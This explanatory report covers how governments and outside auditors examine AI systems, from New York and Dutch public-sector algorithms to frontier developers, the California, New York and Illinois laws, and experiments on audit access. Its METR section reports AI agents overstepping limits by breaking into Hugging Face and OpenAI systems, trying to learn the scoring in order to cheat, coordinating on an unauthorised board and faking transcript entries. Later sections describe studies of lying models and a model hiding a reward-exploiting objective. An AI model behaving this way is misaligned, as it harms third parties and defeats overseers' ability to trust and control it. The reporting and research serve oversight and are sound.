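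New York State published its first inventory of AI systems on 30 December 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that it listed 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. The inventory still omitted the motor vehicles department's facial recognition, eight months after the audit had drawn attention to it. It also omitted everything the State Police use, though Zou found a threat-monitoring service in the state's contract records. Agencies had reported their own systems, and the technology office had not validated their answers. The office's director acknowledged that the list was probably too short.

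Auditors can use contract records in the same way to estimate how many systems an inventory leaves out. Suppose they find 20 AI systems in purchasing records, and only eight of these are in the inventory. The inventory then seems to cover about 40 per cent of systems, so if it lists 19, the true total would be about 48. The estimate assumes that being in one record does not make a system more likely to be in the other. But large and well-known systems tend to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher.

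The city has improved somewhat since 2023. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Comptroller's follow-up on 27 August 2026 found all three earlier recommendations partially implemented. The city still lacked requirements for approving AI tools and for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that agencies still declare their own tools and that risk assessments are often voluntary. City law requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to assess the tools and create a complaints process. By late summer, the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced little else about the office.

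### When inspectors measure errors

Generalists can also determine whether an agency has legal authority to use a system. In 2019 the Dutch Social Insurance Bank tried out software that flagged possible misuse of personal care budgets. The results were promising, but the health minister halted the project because using the software nationwide would have required a change in the law. Nobody had to examine the software to reach that conclusion. The Court pointed out that stopping the project also had drawbacks, since officials went back to laborious manual checks and received fewer warnings.

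Error rates are harder to establish, but official inspectors sometimes report them. In February 2026 a Dutch inspectorate criticised the algorithms that probation staff use in some 44,000 cases a year to judge whether people will reoffend. Judges read the resulting reports when deciding sentences. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time, which would be about 8,800 cases a year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as wrong, because if a model gives someone a 30 per cent chance of reoffending and that person reoffends, the estimate may still have been sound.

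The inspectorate also objected that the data behind one of the algorithms, OxRec, did not reflect the current Dutch offender population. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, replied that the team had adapted the model for Dutch use and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal, according to NL Times (2026). A finding that a test log is missing rarely leads to this kind of dispute, but an office that publishes technical findings needs someone who can defend them, or correct them if the developer is right.

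### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients on their risk of fraud, and investigated people with high scores. According to Compact, the city's audit office warned in 2021 that the model might be using gender and neighbourhood to calculate the risk, which could make it unethical. The city stopped using the model that year. The auditors had identified the right danger while the model was still in use, but they had not measured how it treated different people.

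Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published such an analysis in 2023. After public records requests and months of negotiation, Rotterdam gave its journalists the model, the source code and the training data. It was the only one of the dozens of cities they had contacted that agreed to do so. The journalists found that the model tended to give higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch.

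The paired test for loan applications that differ only in postcode also works here. An analyst changes "man" to "woman" in one recipient's record and compares the scores. Repeating this for thousands of records shows how much gender affects the score, and for whom. It may make little difference for a single person of 60 but push a young parent over the threshold for an investigation. An auditor cannot tell from a list of inputs alone whether gender changes anyone's treatment.

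The training data can help explain why a model learned such a pattern. The Court of Audit illustrated the general problem in 2022 with the example of a city that has pursued one kind of fraud, mostly committed by women, more intensively than others. The effect also depends on how developers treat people who were never checked. Suppose 5 per cent of both men and women on welfare break the rules, and investigators have checked 400 of 1,000 women but only 100 of 1,000 men. They will have caught about 20 women and five men. If the developers train the model only on the people who were checked, the rate of rule-breaking in the data is 5 per cent for both sexes. If they include everyone else and count them as honest, the rate is 2 per cent for women and 0.5 per cent for men, so women look four times as likely to break the rules.

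A generalist needs to know about this problem to ask how the developers classified people whom nobody had investigated. Someone then has to check the answer against the code.

By changing one entry, the outside analysis could show how the model used that entry, but not whether the people the model flagged had committed fraud. To learn that, the city would have to investigate a random sample of recipients and compare the results with those for people the model flagged. The analysis also appeared about two years after the city had stopped using the model. Dutch municipal audit offices have a legal right to a city's files, so an office with a data scientist could make the same measurements without months of negotiation, and while a model is still in use.

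## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Rotterdam's audit office had a legal right to the city's files. Outsiders have rarely had a comparable right at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, they have mostly needed the developer's invitation, even after a serious incident. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate on agreed terms.

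### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions in advance, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for one of these questions, on whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public, except a broad account of the scope and terms.

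OpenAI still gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

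METR also checked whether its set of transcripts was complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Bank examiners make a similar check when they compare a model inventory with suppliers' invoices. METR's check was weaker because OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, but METR's questions about gaps led OpenAI to add to the initial selection of about 285 transcripts.

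No one could have read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts were several times longer than 750,000 words, a length that would take a person about 50 hours to read. The investigators therefore used AI agents for most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data at one point, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. The agents in the incident had also faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and METR might have missed subtler tampering.

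The agreed scope excluded several of the questions that matter most to a regulator. METR did not assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would prevent another incident. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators also could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out some useful experiments. The test contained impossible tasks by mistake, and METR thought these had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. With access to the model, the investigators could have checked this by rerunning the test with only solvable tasks.

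METR reported that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One noted redaction covered how the main model was trained and used, which could bear on the cause. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an investigator who takes no fee can still depend on the company for access.

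METR had questions to answer but no criteria to judge OpenAI against, so its work was not an audit in the strict sense. METR has separately called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess the developer's remedies. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The reader argued that legislators should consider requiring this for incidents above a set severity if companies would not agree to it.

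### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI had no legal duty to report the incident under California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), shows that it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law has applied since January 2026.

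The fourth category comes closest to what happened at OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that a test of hacking ability is not designed to elicit deception, but would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had increased. The company would normally make that judgement first, since the state might not know about the incident.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using them internally. Developers must follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false statements about doing so. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but they do not have to hire an auditor.

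New York's RAISE Act is similar. The final version became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and so has experience of examining companies. Developers will pay for the new office's work.

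Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the requirement as the first of its kind in the United States.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
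|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework required | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
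| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than 10^26 calculations. All three also use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have made the Hugging Face incident reportable.

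### What an Illinois audit will involve

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The auditor does not need a licence or the state's approval. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

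The auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency by checking that it has a framework on the required topics, follows it, updates it and publishes accurate reports on new models. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial accounts, but frontier AI has no settled equivalent, so auditors will have to adapt general standards and may do so in different ways.

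The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wants to repeat a safety test may have to argue that reading the developer's test report is not enough.

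The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The officials who decide whether to act may therefore see less than the auditor did, and they are unlikely to have many AI engineers who could work out what was redacted.

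A bad report has no automatic consequence. The developer can ignore the auditor's recommendations, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to adopt them or explain why it has not. Under the penalty section that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, and an adverse report could provide the evidence. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue. A platform with the same revenue could pay up to $30 million under the EU law. For the largest developers, the Illinois penalty is a far smaller share of revenue. A developer may worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

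### Auditing a company against its own framework

The Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed the framework it wrote itself. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 100 tasks that would help someone make a weapon, and each model completes 40. One developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 30 tasks, the other's once it completes 60, and neither developer adds any. An auditor would report that the first developer had broken its framework and the second had complied, although their models are equally dangerous. The first developer could also be fined because its framework was stricter.

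Developers therefore have a reason to write loose or vague frameworks. The EU's platform audits have a similar weakness, because auditors base their criteria on the platforms' own benchmarks. The state laws limit the problem somewhat by requiring each framework to address ten topics and explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Competitors, journalists and researchers can compare the frameworks and criticise weak ones.

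There is also a case for letting companies write the rules for now, because nobody has established how many dangerous tasks a model can safely complete, and a number that legislators chose in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2028. Checking whether companies keep their own promises is still worthwhile. An auditor might find that a developer never ran a promised test, or ran it on an older model, which the public could not have learned from the framework.

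An audit of this kind can show whether a developer kept its commitments, but it cannot establish that the developer's models are safe. It could do more if a public body set minimum thresholds for every framework, as the European Commission has partly done in its guidelines on protecting children. New York's new office might be able to do this through its power to make rules.

### The frontier auditing proposal

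*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes more ambitious audits. Auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against regulations and the industry's best practice. They would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

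Under the proposal, auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a developer's main public product and never see a riskier model that only its staff use. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, most of the agents ran on a model that was never meant for release. Findings may also apply to only one configuration of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but for the hacking tests OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. An audit of the model with its filters on would have revealed little about how it behaved in those tests.

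Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see and do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a system; read some internal information; interview key staff | Yes, after early pilots |
| 2: moderate | Months | See parts of the system's internals, training logs and records of computing use; repeat some of the company's tests; interview staff across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
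| 3: high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any concern | No |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Enough knowledge of systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception | No |

At the two lower levels, an auditor can find honest mistakes but is less likely to uncover deliberate deception. Auditors at the second level could check some of what they are told, for example by comparing a company's records of computing use with its list of models. Suppose the records show that a company used 100 units of computing power in a year, and the models it has disclosed account for 70. The other 30 might have gone to failed experiments, to serving customers, or to training a model the company has not disclosed. An official could ask the company to account for the difference without understanding how any of the models work.

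METR's investigation does not exactly match any of these levels. The investigators had more information about the agents' reasoning than many auditors would get, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But the investigation took six days, much less time than even a first-level audit is meant to take, and auditors at that level could query the system.

Under the proposal, audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For instance, giving an audited agent access to customers' email changes what it can do, so the auditor may need to examine it again. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, but a developer can release several models in that time.

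To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for lenient auditors. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A state with few engineers could rely on this accreditation instead of assessing each auditor itself.

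Many of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR and other bodies that assess AI companies. This is partly unavoidable, because few other people have done such work. The proposal's claims about the top two levels are also untested. Goyal and colleagues found that the value of more access depends on what the auditor is trying to detect.

### Public expert bodies

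A government could employ the experts itself. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, within its science and technology department. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, including researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and studies how hard their safeguards are to get around. Few regulators could assemble such a team, but several could share its expertise.

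The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It has had a much smaller staff than the British institute, though it can draw on the rest of NIST.

Neither body was set up as a regulator. They have no general power to demand an unreleased model or stop its release, so they have relied on agreements with developers. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading companies had not given the British institute access to models before release, though they had endorsed such testing the previous year. Cooperation then improved, and by the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company that can withdraw its cooperation has some influence over the tester, much as METR described in its footnote.

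Voluntary access is less of a problem when a developer publishes a model's weights. In 2025 the American centre evaluated models that anyone could download from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so it could run the tests it chose without negotiating terms. But downloading a model does not reveal how the company trained it or what other models the company uses internally.

A public body can have stronger powers, as the European Commission does under the EU AI Act. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Investigators with such powers would not need the company to agree to their questions. They would still need enough staff and computing power to use what they received. The computing that METR got free would be a large expense for many regulators.

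Public testers also have a conflict of interest. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may use their models for defence. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise and agility to keep standards high. A public institute could still help in a mainly private system by repeating a few of the auditors' tests each year.

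### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators would write detailed rules, monitor their clients and compete on cost and method. The government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

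An Illinois auditor reports on compliance once a year, but a private regulator of this kind could tell a developer to change a system. Legislators would not have to specify technical tests that might soon be out of date. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, drew on a similar idea. It would have given developers certified by an approved private body some legal protection in lawsuits over harm from their systems.

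The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes and revoking the licences of lax regulators. That could work for frequent harms. If the government required customer service systems to keep dangerous medical advice below one in 10,000 conversations, it could sample conversations and compare the rates among each regulator's clients.

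Judging licensed regulators by their results would work poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government wants each developer's annual chance of causing one to be below 1 in 1,000, but lax regulation has let it reach 1 in 100. With five developers, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 60 per cent, so the lax regulators would probably keep their licences throughout. The government would have to judge them on indirect evidence instead, such as near misses and tests of safeguards, and would need its own experts to do so.

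### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its own auditor, as New York City does for hiring tools and the EU does for platforms. This puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, so the state does not need a large budget. The company can also pick an auditor it trusts to protect its secrets, which matters because a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars.

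An auditor who wants to be hired again by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient. X, for example, replaced its auditor, FTI, after one critical audit. The pressure may be worse in frontier AI because there are few clients. An accounting firm with 1,000 similar clients loses 0.1 per cent of its income if one leaves, while an auditor with four frontier developers as clients would lose a quarter. Illinois's ban on paying for a particular result does not address this, because the developer can still pay the full fee for a critical report and hire another auditor the next year.

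Defenders of the arrangement reply that an auditor's reputation is its main asset, and that nobody would trust a firm known for approving unsafe companies. This argument is stronger when failures soon become public. If a lenient audit of a frontier developer has no visible consequences for ten years, the auditor can earn fees throughout that time without damaging its reputation.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a field experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution limit, and the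 factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Repeating the measurements may have mattered just as much. Pollution also has legal limits and standard measurement methods, which most frontier AI risks lack. But more specialist knowledge would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat, because the auditors who reported false readings knew how to take correct ones.

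An auditor that refuses payment, as METR did, still needs the company's cooperation. An auditor with a legal right to access, data and computing power could criticize the company more freely, even if the company ultimately paid for the audit.

Insurance commissioners already appoint specialists whom the insurer pays. Illinois and New York could do something similar, because both will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. If legislators allowed it, the state could add audit fees to that charge and assign each developer an auditor at random from a list of accredited auditors. A developer could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest or poor security, but could not choose the replacement. Officials could make the assignments without engineers, but they would need either engineers or an accrediting body they trust to draw up the list.

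## An experiment on how much access, data and computing an auditor needs

A state-appointed auditor would still have to decide what to ask the company for. Companies resist showing outsiders the inside of a model, which could expose trade secrets or personal data. A regulator that demands complete access may argue about it for months and then lack the staff to use it. On 25 November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that measured how much extra access improves an audit and whether more data or computing power can make up for a lack of access.

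### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can try every possible input to an AI system, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will cause trouble and can easily miss unusual failures. A developer that knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a mistake, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether dangerous abilities the developer suppressed come back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the code, documents, training data and results of the developer's own tests.

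Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, disagreed in the mathbabe blog post *black box auditing is fine* (2024). O'Neil uses all the available historical data, which shows how a system treated real people, instead of inventing inputs. O'Neil accepts that a black-box audit cannot locate a fault, but argues that an auditor only has to decide whether something is going wrong.

Each side seems to have had a different kind of system in mind. A biased loan model leaves thousands of decisions that an auditor can count, while a language model may misbehave only in situations that nobody has thought to test. Work on frontier models has mostly favoured deeper access. Brundage and colleagues treat black-box access as the minimum, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that black-box access with little time and information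 gives at most basic assurance.

### Why a fairness gap needs data

Suppose a lender's model approves 50 per cent of the men in a sample and 40 per cent of the women, and the sample contains 100 of each. The gap is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) = 0.07, or 7 points

The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it includes zero, so the auditor cannot rule out that the model approves men and women at the same rate.

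| People in each group | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | −4 to 24 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 3 to 17 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6 to 14 points |

An auditor needs four times as many records to halve the error. Reading the model's weights would not by itself narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from which applicants happened to be in the sample.

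Real groups can be very small. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates by race in diabetes data using 43 hospital visits from one group and 31 from another. In 17 of the study's 60 pass-or-fail results, the interval included the pass mark, a gap of 5 points. Six of those 17 results changed when the researchers ran the same model with different numerical settings, but none of the other 43 results changed. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that a common way of calculating such intervals, which redraws the sample at random many times, is unreliable for extremely small groups.

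### How the experiment works

Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a small neural network called a probe. They trained each probe on examples with known answers, then tested it on new examples.

The researchers varied the probe's access, data and computing. The probe first received only the model's final answer, then the raw score behind it, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The researchers revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They varied data by changing the number of queries, and computing by changing the number of parameters in the probe, which are the values it adjusts as it learns. They ran every combination 64 times, changing the random starting conditions and usually the data.

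| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
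| Measure of success | Average error in the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |

The classifiers sort cases into two classes, such as approve and refuse. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie, or altered answer, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The researchers plotted the results as level curves, each joining combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. Suppose an auditor does as well with 1,000 answers as with 300 answers and their raw scores. Both combinations lie on the same curve, so a company that wants to keep the scores secret could offer 700 more answers instead. If no number of extra answers would make up for the missing scores, the company could not withhold them without weakening the audit.

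### Estimating a fairness gap

Each of the 1,650 classifiers used five inputs, including membership in one of two groups. The researchers produced gaps of many sizes by rewarding some classifiers in training for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from a set of queries, half from each group.

Data made a large difference. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs. The result supports O'Neil's position, at least for averages.

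Larger probes also reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, but that result probably matters less in practice, because an official can subtract one approval rate from the other in a spreadsheet. With 100 queries, the probe in the main analysis had to learn how to extract that gap from 5,450 numbers.

Even 100 queries is a small sample. With 50 people in each group and the approval rates in the lending example, simple subtraction would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Many regulators can demand thousands of records, and with that much data, deeper access would presumably add even less.

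### Detecting altered answers

An auditor who relies on a company's answers has to trust that they are the model's real outputs. A lender could, for example, receive a test application that its model would refuse and return the approval that the model gave to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by replacing a classifier's response with its response to a nearby input. They chose a substitute that received the opposite decision with similar confidence, so that an unusual score would not reveal the switch.

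With only yes-or-no answers, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because an approval looks the same for every applicant. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and more computing rarely helped.

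Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.69, so an auditor who saw every layer would still often be wrong. The fraud was much easier to catch in a trial version that used the nearest input with the opposite decision without matching its confidence. Such inputs tended to be borderline cases with scores close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

These results support Casper and colleagues' warning about developers who adjust their answers to the tests. They also show a weakness in O'Neil's method, which depends on honest records. But a regulator can check records in ways the probe could not. Officials can watch staff run the model, as bank examiners sometimes do, or compare the lender's data with the letters it sent to applicants. The experiment did not test what happens if a dishonest company also falsifies the hidden layers, which Goyal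 and colleagues expect to be harder than changing a single answer.

### Detecting lies by language models

For the third task, the researchers used an existing collection of conversations in which language models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one example, a user asks whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and Llama, which has been told to lie, replies that it is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction to lie.

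The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer provided most of the benefit of access. An auditor with that layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. Word probabilities helped less. An auditor who had them needed somewhere between 560 and 1,000 conversations to match one who had 3,000 conversations without them.

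The value of access also depended on the model. With a 2,000-parameter probe and 3,000 conversations, the reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. For Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving the results, and more data could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma might therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

Computing power was the cheapest of the three resources. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did about as well as the best probe in almost every case. Extracting the internal data from all four models for the main test took a total of 2.4 hours of processor time, which would cost about $7 if a suitable processor rents for $3 an hour.

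The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. In one new test, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous technology, and the model lied by choosing a different answer from its usual one. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on these lies, although Qwen's scored 0.74. Extra training data made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting new kinds of lies. They may have learned to detect whether a model had been told to lie, rather than whether it was lying.

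### A search for a hidden objective

In all three tasks, the probe's target was specified in advance. A 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, was more open-ended. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of auditors then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

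This result favours deeper access, but only four teams took part. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail was the query-only team. The successful teams also had both weights and training data, so the result does not show which of the two mattered. The exercise is hard to repeat because auditors cannot search again once they know the answer and, according to *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, there are too few experts to form many new teams. Anthropic later reproduced the hidden objective in another model and reported that simple black-box methods failed to uncover it.

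In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams, which allowed many more trials. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The investigator could make ten guesses per attempt. When it could only chat with a model, it found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. Its success rate rose to 58 per cent when a second AI system also wrote many varied passages for the model to continue. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some models. On those trained most effectively not to confess, however, the investigator did slightly worse on average with these tools than with chat alone.

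The best tool in that study was black-box, but it used a kind of query that an ordinary chat window does not offer. An auditor may therefore gain more from permission to query a model in unusual ways than from access to its weights. But the investigator was a fairly small AI model, and a better one might make better use of the internal data.

### How far the results apply

The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment were tiny and trained on invented data. A real credit model may use hundreds of inputs, and its errors may be concentrated among unusual applicants. The language models were much closer to real products, but the researchers tested them for only one kind of problem.

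The simulated auditors also had an advantage that real ones rarely have. For the fairness task, the researchers trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they already knew, a collection that a regulator investigating its first hiring tool would not have.

However, the results are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because the researchers tried only certain probe designs. An auditor with enough genuine answers from one model could, for example, build an imitation of that model and look for replies that do not match the imitation, which might detect altered answers that these probes missed. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to training data or internal documents, which Casper and colleagues consider important.

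### What a regulator with little money could demand

A regulator that wants to find out whether a system treats groups differently on average should ask for the decision records before the model. A sample of 1,000 people per group is a reasonable target for detecting a gap of about 10 points, while a gap of 5 points needs about four times as many. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* notes that organisations often withhold such data for privacy, secrecy or commercial reasons. A regulator with legal powers is better placed to get it than an independent researcher.

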